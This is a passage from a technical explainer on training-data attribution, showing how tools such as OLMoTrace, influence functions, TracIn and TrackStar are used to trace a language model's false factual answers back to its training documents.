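*Infini-gram mini* (2025) reduces the index to 0.44 times the size of the original text, but retrieving a 3,000-character document takes seconds instead of milliseconds, and searching for two names in the same document becomes impractical. The original infini-gram is therefore better for comparing Sydney and Canberra.

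Both tools find only exact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches corpora of the same scale and also finds matches with words inserted, deleted or replaced by others of similar meaning. It could match "Sydney is the capital city of Australia" to "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A sentence with a different word order, such as "Australia has its capital in Sydney", may still need its own query.

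### Tracing a whole answer with OLMoTrace

With infini-gram, the investigator has to choose the phrases to look up. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a system built on infini-gram, checks an entire answer automatically. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose complete training data is public. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents.

OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeping each stretch within a single sentence. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, contains about 105,000 possible stretches. To avoid testing each one separately, the system runs one search per token, on the text from that token to the end of the answer.

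That long string almost never exists in the corpus, but the search still finds where it would belong in the sorted list. One of the two entries next to that position must share the longest opening with the string, so comparing the string with both gives the longest match starting at that token. The system runs these searches in parallel.

It then scores each stretch by multiplying together the overall frequencies of its tokens, so long stretches with unusual words get the lowest scores. It keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, which are the most distinctive. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for a 458-token answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches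 and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

In a fact-checking example from the OLMoTrace paper, an OLMo model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted these words and listed ten training documents containing them. A user can open a document, read up to 500 tokens of context and, for most pretraining documents, follow a link to the original web page. The user then has to judge whether the source is reliable and whether the words mean the same thing in context.

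This claim is true, but an investigator can examine a false one in the same way. Suppose OLMoTrace highlights "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and shows a travel blog and a quiz about common mistakes. The blog presents the sentence as fact, so it is a supporting document, meaning a training document that states or entails the model's claim. The quiz contains the same words but contradicts the claim.

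OLMoTrace is better at finding examples than at counting them. It shows a random ten documents when a stretch of text appears in more than ten. It may also leave out the false claim if the words are common and other stretches are more distinctive. An investigator should also search for the claim directly in infini-gram.

### How well counts predict errors

Counts of exact phrases in the training corpus are only a weak guide to whether an answer is false. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters. They measured how often sequences of up to five tokens from each question and answer appeared in the corpus.

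On open questions, the frequency of the question's phrases was a weak predictor of whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of about 0.6. On questions about a supplied passage, it had no measurable predictive value. The average probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor on all three datasets. The most frequent answers were also often false.

The researchers then trained classifiers on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Adding corpus counts to token probabilities raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on the passage questions. On a third dataset, NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%.

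The larger gain is less impressive than it looks. A simple cutoff on token probability scored 64.2% on NQ-Open, better than the decision tree without counts, and results varied widely between runs. Some of the improvement also came from recognising answers that contained only "Q:", the label for a new question. Detecting these formatting failures reveals little about the source of false facts.

The study also found that 44.4% of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, and 21.1% of the four-token sequences, did not appear anywhere in the 1.3 trillion-token corpus. The missing sequences included ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him". Failing to find a false sentence word for word in the corpus is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not learn the claim from the corpus.

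### Searching by meaning

An investigator can find paraphrases by comparing the meaning of passages instead of their wording. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues used this approach in *Un-Attributability* (2025) to identify outputs with no close match in the training data. They divided the corpora of two small open model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, into passages of up to 512 tokens and turned each passage into a vector that represents its meaning. For each model output, they retrieved the 100 passages with the most similar vectors, then used a more precise model to find the best match.

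A similarity score is hard to interpret on its own, so Davydov and colleagues divided it by the average score for human writing that was not in the training data. If an output's best match scores 0.72 and the human average is 0.80, the ratio is 0.9. A ratio below 1 means the output is less similar to its best match in the corpus than new human writing is on average, and they call such outputs novel.

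Un-attributability measures whether an output resembles training text, not whether it is true or what caused it. On the factual and mathematical questions, the researchers analysed only correct answers, so their results don't show whether false answers are more novel than true ones. The method may rate "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as a close match for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", since only one word differs. An investigator can use it to collect candidate passages but still has to read them to see which city they name. Searches based on shared words are simpler than methods that estimate causal influence, and often better at finding documents that state a fact.

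### Comparing a model before and after tuning

When a developer publishes both a base model and its tuned version, comparing them helps show whether the error arose before or during tuning. The investigator gives both models the same question and measures the probabilities of the true and false answers, or samples repeatedly at temperature 1. A base model may not answer a bare question, so the prompt should begin with a few example questions and answers on other subjects. The tuned model should receive the same text, because its usual chat format would add a second difference.

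| Base model's answers | Tuned model's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "Sydney" | Mostly "Sydney" | The error dates from pretraining and survived tuning |
| Mostly "Canberra" | Mostly "Sydney" | Tuning introduced or strengthened the error |
| Many different cities | Mostly "Sydney" | The model had not learned the fact in pretraining, and tuning made one guess dominant |

Tuning can increase or reduce factual errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so the base model may repeat a falsehood that the tuned model does not. They also cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which tuning on new information first lowered the rate of false answers and later raised it. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, but that reinforcement learning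 weakened the match. A tuned model's confidence in "Sydney" may therefore overstate how firmly pretraining established that answer.

If the base model mostly answers "Canberra" but gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4, a small shift during tuning could make "Sydney" the more likely answer. Pretraining would then have contributed to the error, even though the error appeared only after tuning. Where possible, the investigator should compare probabilities as well as the most common answers.

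Earlier versions of the base model, saved during pretraining, can narrow the date further, but one saved version isn't enough. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models' answers follow what is true or what merely sounds true. The prompts contained obvious examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, followed by questions about surprising truths and common misconceptions. Models switched back and forth between the two behaviours during pretraining instead of steadily improving. If an error appears in one saved version, the investigator should check whether it persists in the next few before looking for a cause in the text the model was trained on at that point.

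The training data can help confirm when in training the error arose. OLMoTrace covers the 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, 34 billion tokens from a middle stage and 1.6 billion from later tuning. If the false claim appears only in the tuning data and the error appears only after tuning, the two findings support each other. The index omits middle-stage sources that were already in the pretraining data, so a page listed under pretraining may also have been used in the middle stage.

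Tuning also changes a model's phrasing. Davydov and colleagues found that the tuned SmolLM2 models produced text less like the pretraining corpus than the base models did. An investigator who finds no match for a tuned model's sentence should therefore also search for the base model's wording.

### What a match leaves open

A document that supports a false claim shows that the model could have learned the claim from its training data, but doesn't prove that it did. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the output. Suppose an investigator finds a single blog that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, in a corpus with thousands of accurate pages about Canberra. Finding the blog doesn't show whether the model learned the error from it, from a paraphrase on another site, or from accurate pages that mention Sydney and Australia together.

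Failing to find a match is also inconclusive. A search for the full statement would miss the claim if it appears in another language, in a table, or across two sentences such as "Australia is a large country. Its capital is Sydney." The evidence that the claim is absent is stronger if the investigator has searched for many wordings, read the documents that mention both names and found nothing. Even then, the absence of false text doesn't show whether the cause was a rare fact or a misleading association, so the investigator still needs to count how often the true claim and each pair of names appear.

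Removing documents and training again, as Kandpal and colleagues did, directly tests whether those documents mattered. They deleted the text behind hundreds of questions at once, so they measured the combined effect of large groups of documents. They could not determine which page, or even which hundred pages, the model had learned a particular fact from.

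## Estimating which training documents influenced the answer

The ideal test of whether a single page made a model say "Sydney" is to train the model again without that page, which is called leave-one-out retraining. If the probability of "Sydney" changes, the page is an influential document, even if it is not a supporting document (one that states the claim).

Running this test on every passage is infeasible. The English part of C4, a public collection of web text, contains 365 million passages, so testing each one would take 365 million training runs. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) points out that one run per passage might not be enough, because training is partly random. It describes an alternative that trains models on random subsets of the data, then fits a score for each document so that the scores of the documents in a subset predict the output of the model trained on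 it. These scores are good at predicting the effect of changing the data, but computing them can still take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

Training data attribution methods link an output to particular training documents. For large models, most of these methods estimate the effect of retraining from an existing model's gradients, without retraining it.

### Deriving the influence function

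The best-known estimate is the influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to neural networks. The method uses the gradient of a document's loss, which lists, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It also uses the Hessian, $H$, which describes the curvature of the average training loss. The Hessian is a square table showing how the loss's slope with respect to each weight changes as each weight moves.

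The derivation has five steps:

1. Training on $n$ documents finds the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss, $J(\theta)$. At the lowest point every slope is zero, so $\nabla J(\hat\theta) = 0$.
2. Now count document $z$ slightly more, by an amount $\epsilon$. Training minimises $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$, where $L$ is the document's own loss, and the lowest point moves by some amount $\Delta$.
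3. Every slope must also be zero at the new lowest point. For a small move, the slopes of the average loss there are about $H\Delta$, so $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$.
4. Solving for the move gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
5. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the log probability of "Sydney". Multiplying its gradient by the move gives the change in $f$:

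$$\text{change in } f \approx -\epsilon\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Removing the document corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

A toy model with two weights shows what the Hessian contributes. Suppose the model's score for "Sydney" is $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, so the gradient of the score is $(1, 1)$. Eight of its ten training documents affect only $\theta_1$ and the other two affect only $\theta_2$. Each document has a target for its weight, and its loss is half the squared distance between the weight and that target. Training therefore sets each weight to the average of its documents' targets.

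Document A is one of the eight, and its target is 1.6 above their average, so its gradient is $(-1.6, 0)$. Document B is one of the two, and its target is 1 above their average, so its gradient is $(0, -1)$. The Hessian and its inverse are

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Removing A should change the score by about $\frac{1}{10} \times 1.25 \times (-1.6) = -0.2$, and removing B by about $\frac{1}{10} \times 5 \times (-1) = -0.5$. In this model, the effect of retraining is easy to calculate.

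| Document removed | Product of the gradients, without the Hessian | Influence estimate | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.6 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

Leaving out the Hessian makes A look more influential than B, because it ignores how many other documents constrain each one's weight, seven for A and only one for B. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. With the Hessian, the estimate correctly ranks B above A but gives only half of B's true effect. The formula assumes a tiny change, and removing B takes away one of the two documents that constrain its weight.

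Suppose instead that the two documents behind $\theta_2$ have the same target. Training fits it exactly, so both gradients are zero and the formula gives each document an influence of zero. This is correct, since removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both would leave the weight undetermined. For the same reason, an influence function can miss a false claim that appears on many pages.

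The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, but neither is true of a large language model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the formula instead estimates how the weights would shift if the model trained a little more on the document while a penalty kept its weights and outputs close to their present values. They expect this estimate to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

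### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 quintillion entries, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. An investigator would also need the gradient of every candidate document. Grosse and colleagues note that computing these gradients for a whole corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, and that a simple implementation would repeat the work for every question.

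TracIn avoids the Hessian by asking how much a document lowered the loss during training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with a single training step. A step on document $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss on the answer under investigation, $z'$, therefore falls by about $\eta$ times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these amounts over every step that used the document:

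$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Documents with positive scores are "proponents" of the answer, and those with negative scores are "opponents". Developers rarely save the weights after every step, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

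TracIn also differs from influence functions in how it treats repeated text. Deleting one of a thousand identical pages may change nothing, but the checkpoint version of TracIn gives all thousand the same score. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is useful for finding a repeated falsehood. But the score divides up credit for what the model learned and doesn't predict what the model would output without a particular page.

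EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used on models with up to 52 billion parameters, keeps the Hessian but simplifies it. It treats each layer separately and assumes that the activations entering a layer are independent of the gradients at its output. This lets it approximate the layer's Hessian with two smaller matrices, one for inputs and one for outputs, and a correction that rescales the result in each direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, EK-FAC stores about three million numbers instead of a trillion. The researchers applied it only to feed-forward layers and, for most experiments, scanned at least 10 million text sequences, a fraction of the corpus.

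Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, replaces the network with a simpler model. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights near their final values, which reduces the problem to logistic regression. A standard formula then estimates the effect of removing an example. TRAK also shortens each gradient vector by multiplying it by a random matrix. On small image and text classifiers, Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match the method based on random subsets while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

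### The first tests on facts

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a particular factual claim. The main difficulty was knowing which examples had actually taught the claim. They solved it by finding facts that the model mT5 could not produce, fine-tuning it on Wikipedia sentences that stated them, and testing only the facts it then got right. In a second dataset, they invented both the entities and the facts, so neither could have appeared in the model's earlier training data.

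The researchers compared attribution methods with BM25, a standard text search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank. For each question, a method scores 1 divided by the position of the first supporting example in its list, so it scores 0.25 if that example comes fourth. These scores are averaged over all questions.

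| Method, using the fine-tuned model | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| Similarity of the model's hidden states | 0.643 | 0.996 |
| TracIn | 0.486 | 1.000 |

BM25 did best on real facts even though it doesn't use the model. One reason is that the questions and the Wikipedia sentences shared many words. This advantage was smaller for the invented entities, which had several names, such as "4-entity" and "IV-entity". Another reason is what the researchers call saturation. If a model already predicts a fact correctly, or nearly does, its gradients for that fact are close to zero and TracIn has little to detect. The invented facts removed this problem.

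These scores are upper limits for TracIn and the hidden-state method, because both ranked only a few hundred candidates per question, including every correct one.

### TrackStar and a full pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) extended fact tracing to a model's entire pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English C4, which has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and developed a method called TrackStar to search every passage.

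TrackStar starts with the gradient of a passage's loss. It divides each entry by that entry's typical size, which the training algorithm had already recorded, so that a few unusually large entries don't dominate. It then uses random matrices to compress the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536. Finally, it corrects for curvature and scales the result to a length of one. In symbols,

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z,q) = \frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert}\cdot\frac{G(q)}{\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

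where $V$ holds the typical squared sizes, $P$ is the random projection, $R$ approximates the Hessian and $q$ is the question with its answer. $R$ also reduces the weight of features that all the test questions share. Otherwise, passages that merely resemble the question's template, such as "is located in the following country", would crowd the list.

The researchers calculated these numbers once for each passage and reused them for every question. The index takes up 87 terabytes. Scaling to a length of one was essential because long, repetitive passages have large gradients and would otherwise rank highly for unrelated questions. In a version without the curvature correction, removing the scaling cut the mean reciprocal rank from 0.252 to 0.003.

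The researchers tested the methods on 5,415 facts. To measure support, they used an entailment model to check whether each retrieved passage stated or implied the answer. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed. They averaged this change over each method's top ten passages. The table shows the results for the true answers.

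| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of the first supporting passage | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, a search by meaning | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. The contrast is clearer in a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, because the dataset recorded which sentences stated each fact. Training on those sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52% on average, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

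The single-step test measures how one more training step on a passage would change the finished model. It doesn't measure how the model would differ if the passage had been left out of training. A model could have learned a fact from a page early in training and barely change when trained on that page again at the end. The Wikipedia results fit this explanation. Sentences that stated a fact raised the probability of the true answer by only 0.32% when the model already answered correctly, but by 1.10% when it answered wrongly. Even in those cases, the passages TrackStar chose had a larger effect, at 1.42%.

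### Why influential documents often don't state the answer

Many of the passages TrackStar retrieves seem to strengthen a general expectation. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top passage was about another man named Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have learned only that people with this name tend to be Ethiopian. About 62% of all retrieved passages contained at least part of the answer's name, which could make the model more likely to give that answer to many questions.

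Other passages show the form of an answer. When the question was whom Disneyland is named after, the top result explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Some provide one step of an inference. For example, one page says that the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess for his native language. A few results look like noise. When the question was which city Cadillac was founded in, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

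TrackStar's results also depended on how common the fact was. When a fact's subject and answer appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the results stated the fact. The share was lower for the most common facts, possibly because the model had learned them early and their gradients had become small. For rare facts, the model seems to rely more on partial matches. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar's results contained more supporting passages as model size and training time increased, so the gap between support and influence may be smaller in today's larger models.

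Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. By this measure, "Australia's capital is Sydney" could strongly influence the answer to a question about Australia's capital, while "Sydney is Australia's capital" might have almost no effect, even though both sentences make the same claim.

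### What TrackStar found behind wrong answers

Most of the TrackStar study concerns true answers, but one analysis covers errors. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 1,592 of the 5,415 questions incorrectly. For each of these, the researchers retrieved the ten passages that scored highest for the model's wrong answer. They sorted the passages by whether each one stated that answer, mentioned both the subject and the answer without connecting them, mentioned only one of the two, or mentioned neither.

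At least one of the ten retrieved passages supported what the model said for 28.5% of the wrong answers, or about 450. Only 7.1% of all the retrieved passages did so, roughly 1,100 of 15,920, which is on average between two and three for each answer that had any support.

When the researchers read the examples, they found that many of the answers counted as errors were acceptable alternatives that the test had marked as wrong. The results therefore don't show that false text caused up to 28.5% of the errors.

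| Question | Model's answer | Reference answer | A highly ranked passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Ricky Gervais work as? | Actor | Comedian | A fan calls him a brilliant actor, director and writer |
| In which country is Victoria Park? | United Kingdom | Australia | A description of Victoria Park in London |
| In which country is "City"? | United States | Finland | A page about the town of Many, Louisiana |
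| In which language is *Présent*? | English | French | A website notice, repeated many times, that an entry is available only in English and certain other languages |

In the first three cases, the passage supports the model's answer, and the problem is mainly in the question or the reference. Gervais is both an actor and a comedian, there are Victoria Parks in both countries, and the "City" in the third question is ambiguous. The fourth answer is a real error, but the passage contains no claim about *Présent*. It repeats the word "English" many times, which may have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about language.

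Chang and colleagues later prepared the wrong answers for other researchers to study. They removed clearly ambiguous questions and outputs that didn't respond to the question, which left 966 answers, about 61% of the original set. They did not recalculate the share with supporting passages, but it would probably be well below 28.5%, since many of the supported answers were acceptable alternatives.

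Most of the retrieved passages only partly matched the question or answer. The researchers conclude that the model's wrong answers are often guesses from partial information. The correct answer about Alemayehu Shumye may have been the same kind of guess. If so, removing the pages that led to a wrong guess could also prevent some correct answers.

Mistakes by the entailment model that sorted the passages could change these figures considerably. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it marked as supporting did not support the answer, and 11% of those it marked as not supporting did support it. Many of these mistakes were borderline cases, in which a passage implied a fact without strictly entailing it. If the same error rates applied to the wrong answers, the true share of supporting passages would be about 16% instead of 7.1%, and most passages would still not support the model's answer.

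TrackStar also misses supporting text. For true answers, it found a supporting passage in the top ten for 51.5% of facts, compared with 84.5% for BM25. So false pages may exist for some of the errors where TrackStar found none, and an investigator looking for them would benefit from also using a text search such as BM25. The study's single-step tests also measured changes in the probability of the true answers, so they don't show how much the passages behind a wrong answer raised its probability.

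### The search for one guilty document

These findings make it unlikely that a typical false answer comes from a single document. An influence ranking always puts some document first, even if that document had little effect on the answer. TrackStar's scores can't show how large the effect was, because they measure the similarity between two scaled gradients and can't be read as changes in probability.

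In the scores that Grosse and colleagues report, an influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a training sequence would raise the log probability of the answer by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. In the eight cases they plotted, influences above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Suppose a group of pages raised the probability of "Sydney" from 1% to 50%, which is an increase of 3.9 in log probability. If each page had an influence of 0.1 and the effects added up, the group would contain about 39 pages.

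Influence is spread unevenly across training sequences. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of the sequences scanned accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. But 1% of a large corpus is still millions of sequences, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that the outputs they studied came from the combined contributions of many training examples.

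A single document could still determine the model's answer about a very obscure fact. If only one page in the corpus mentions a person and it gives the wrong birth date, removing that page would probably stop the model from giving that date. The model might then guess a different wrong date, so the page would explain why the model gave that particular date but not why it failed to give the correct one.

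For most errors, it makes more sense to look for groups of documents than for single documents. An investigator could sort the highest-ranked pages into those that call Sydney the capital, those that mention Sydney and Australia together, and those that only share the form of the question. The investigator could then test the most common type by removing or adding the whole group. The sum of the documents' individual scores only roughly predicts the effect, because documents can duplicate or reinforce each other.

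The choice of method can change which group of documents seems most important. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view, and that someone could choose the method that supports the conclusion they want. The ranking also doesn't show how to repair the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Any ranking is a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the data, because *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data.

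### Tracing concepts and internal units

Part of the problem may be that an ordinary influence function starts from one exact string of text, so it tends to find documents with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept inside the model instead. It represents the concept as a direction $v$ in the model's activations, such as one learned by a probe, and replaces the gradient of the answer's probability with the gradient of the activation along $v$. The rest of the calculation is almost the same.

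In one example, a model trained on harmful opinions answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept influence picked out data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which fits the harmful behaviour better.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the highest-scoring examples from four fine-tuning datasets and retraining. Removing the examples chosen by concept influence reduced the unwanted behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly each example activates the concept, ranked 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data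 came from a very different subject, such as mathematics problems with mistakes. They studied traits such as malice and flattery, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a factual error about a capital city.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits a simple regression model to a network's internal features and estimates how training examples affect that regression.

A third method traces individual parts of the network to training examples. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the examples that create induction heads, which are attention components that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. Induction heads could help a model copy a false statement from its prompt.

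The researchers calculated influence using only the weights of the attention heads they were studying, in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models with up to 10% of the examples removed or duplicated. Removing the most influential examples suppressed the heads or delayed their appearance, and duplicating them made the heads appear sooner. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Many of the most influential examples were repetitive code, markup or meaningless strings, so the documents that most helped a model learn to copy "Sydney" from a prompt might not mention Australia at all.

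In both experiments, the heads eventually reached about the same strength as before. They began to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the training examples. The most influential examples changed how quickly the heads formed, but the heads depended on patterns found throughout the corpus.

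## Controlled tests of influence scores

To test whether a high influence score points to a real source, researchers need cases where they already know the source. They can create such cases by training a second model without the text that supports a fact, or by teaching a model facts they invented.

### Deleting the text behind a fact

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2 models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that supported certain facts. The two full corpora were 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

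The facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, came from a benchmark that offers about 32 candidate answers per fact and phrases each fact in three ways. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the correct answer highest in all three phrasings. The researchers considered only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. For those the full model had learned, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity was very common, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the corpus too much.

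| Corpus | Supported facts | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy after deletion | Facts only the full model knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 |

Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points because gains on some facts partly offset losses on others. The full Common Corpus model got about 113 facts right, and the filtered model failed on nearly half of them. The filtered model also got about 30 facts right that the full model got wrong. On Wikipedia, the filtered model failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts the full model got right, and it correctly answered about 158 that the full model got wrong.

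Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between facts. For instance, a model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw is less likely to answer "Warsaw" instead of "Prague" when asked for the Czech capital. Chance may also have contributed, because the researchers trained each model only once and presented the data to the two models in different orders. Chance can also remove facts, so some of the 52 and 261 facts may not have depended on the deleted text.

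After the deletion, the models still gave correct answers for more than half of the facts that the full models got right. The filter may have missed some supporting sentences that used unusual names, or the models may have produced the correct answers from related facts and general patterns in names.

### What the top-ranked sentences contained

The researchers then tested whether influence functions could find the deleted sentences behind the 52 and 261 facts. For each fact, they mixed its supporting sentences with five million others. They ranked each sentence $z$ by its influence on the true statement minus its influence on a false version:

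$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, \text{true}) - I(z, \text{false})$$

A sentence that makes "Warsaw" and "Prague" equally more likely as the capital of Poland gets a score of zero.

Sentences that mentioned both entities made up at most 35% of the top ten sentences for Common Corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. TrackStar did best on facts, and K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, came close. The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", so part of the difficulty is specific to facts.

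On Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the rest shared only a phrase such as "capital of". About 22% of the top sentences had no main verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). The researchers had scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

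These results support the optimistic view that influence scores find relevant text on average. The methods did far better than random selection, which would put a supporting sentence in the top ten about once in 5,000 tries if a fact had 100 such sentences among five million. A sentence that mentions only Warsaw may also teach a model that Warsaw is a Polish city. The researchers had deleted many such sentences as possible support, but counted them as misses when they calculated the 35% and 26%, so those figures may be too low.

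Someone investigating a single error who opened the ten top-ranked Wikipedia sentences would find, on average, fewer than three that mentioned both entities, and even those might not state the fact. The list would be a reasonable place to look for a cause, but it would rarely be enough to identify one.

### Why repeated facts are harder to trace

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented facts instead of deleting them. For their benchmark, CATT, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions that each return a fixed value. The function "f2", for example, returns "v2" whatever number it receives. They added the names as new tokens, so the model could have learned the facts only from these documents. In a second task, the model learned invented rules for sorting objects into two queues.

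The benchmark changes one property of the data at a time. If $N$ documents state a fact, a method's recall is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top $N$. With 50 function facts, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Every other gradient method stayed below 0.35, and on the sorting rules no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

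The researchers then added distractors such as "The output of g2(67) is v2", which copied the wording of the test question and gave the same answer but described a different function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero no matter how many documents stated each fact, and EK-FAC's recall also fell. In the Australian example, "The capital of New South Wales is Sydney" would be a distractor because it is true but has nearly the same words as the false claim.

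A score can be correct and still have low recall, since each of 50 documents that state the same fact may have little influence alone. But the scores also rank unrelated documents above the only ones that could have taught the fact, which would mislead an investigator.

BM25 did well throughout, even where the gradient methods missed the evidence, because the questions and supporting documents shared unusual names.

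### How confident predictions hide the evidence

The standard gradient calculation averages over all the tokens in a document, although only a few may state the fact. It also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$ for a token to which the model gives probability $p$. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their slopes with respect to $p$ are

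$$-\frac{1}{p} \quad \text{and} \quad -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The first is $1-p$ times the second, so the same relation holds for the gradients with respect to the model's weights:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Cross-entropy scales a token's log-odds gradient by one minus the token's predicted probability. Suppose a trained model predicts "v2" with probability 0.99 in a document about f2, and an arbitrary number elsewhere in the document with probability 0.2. The scaling factors are then 0.01 and 0.8. If the two tokens would otherwise contribute equally, the arbitrary number counts 80 times as much as the token that states the fact. This is a token-level version of the saturation problem that Akyürek and colleagues described.

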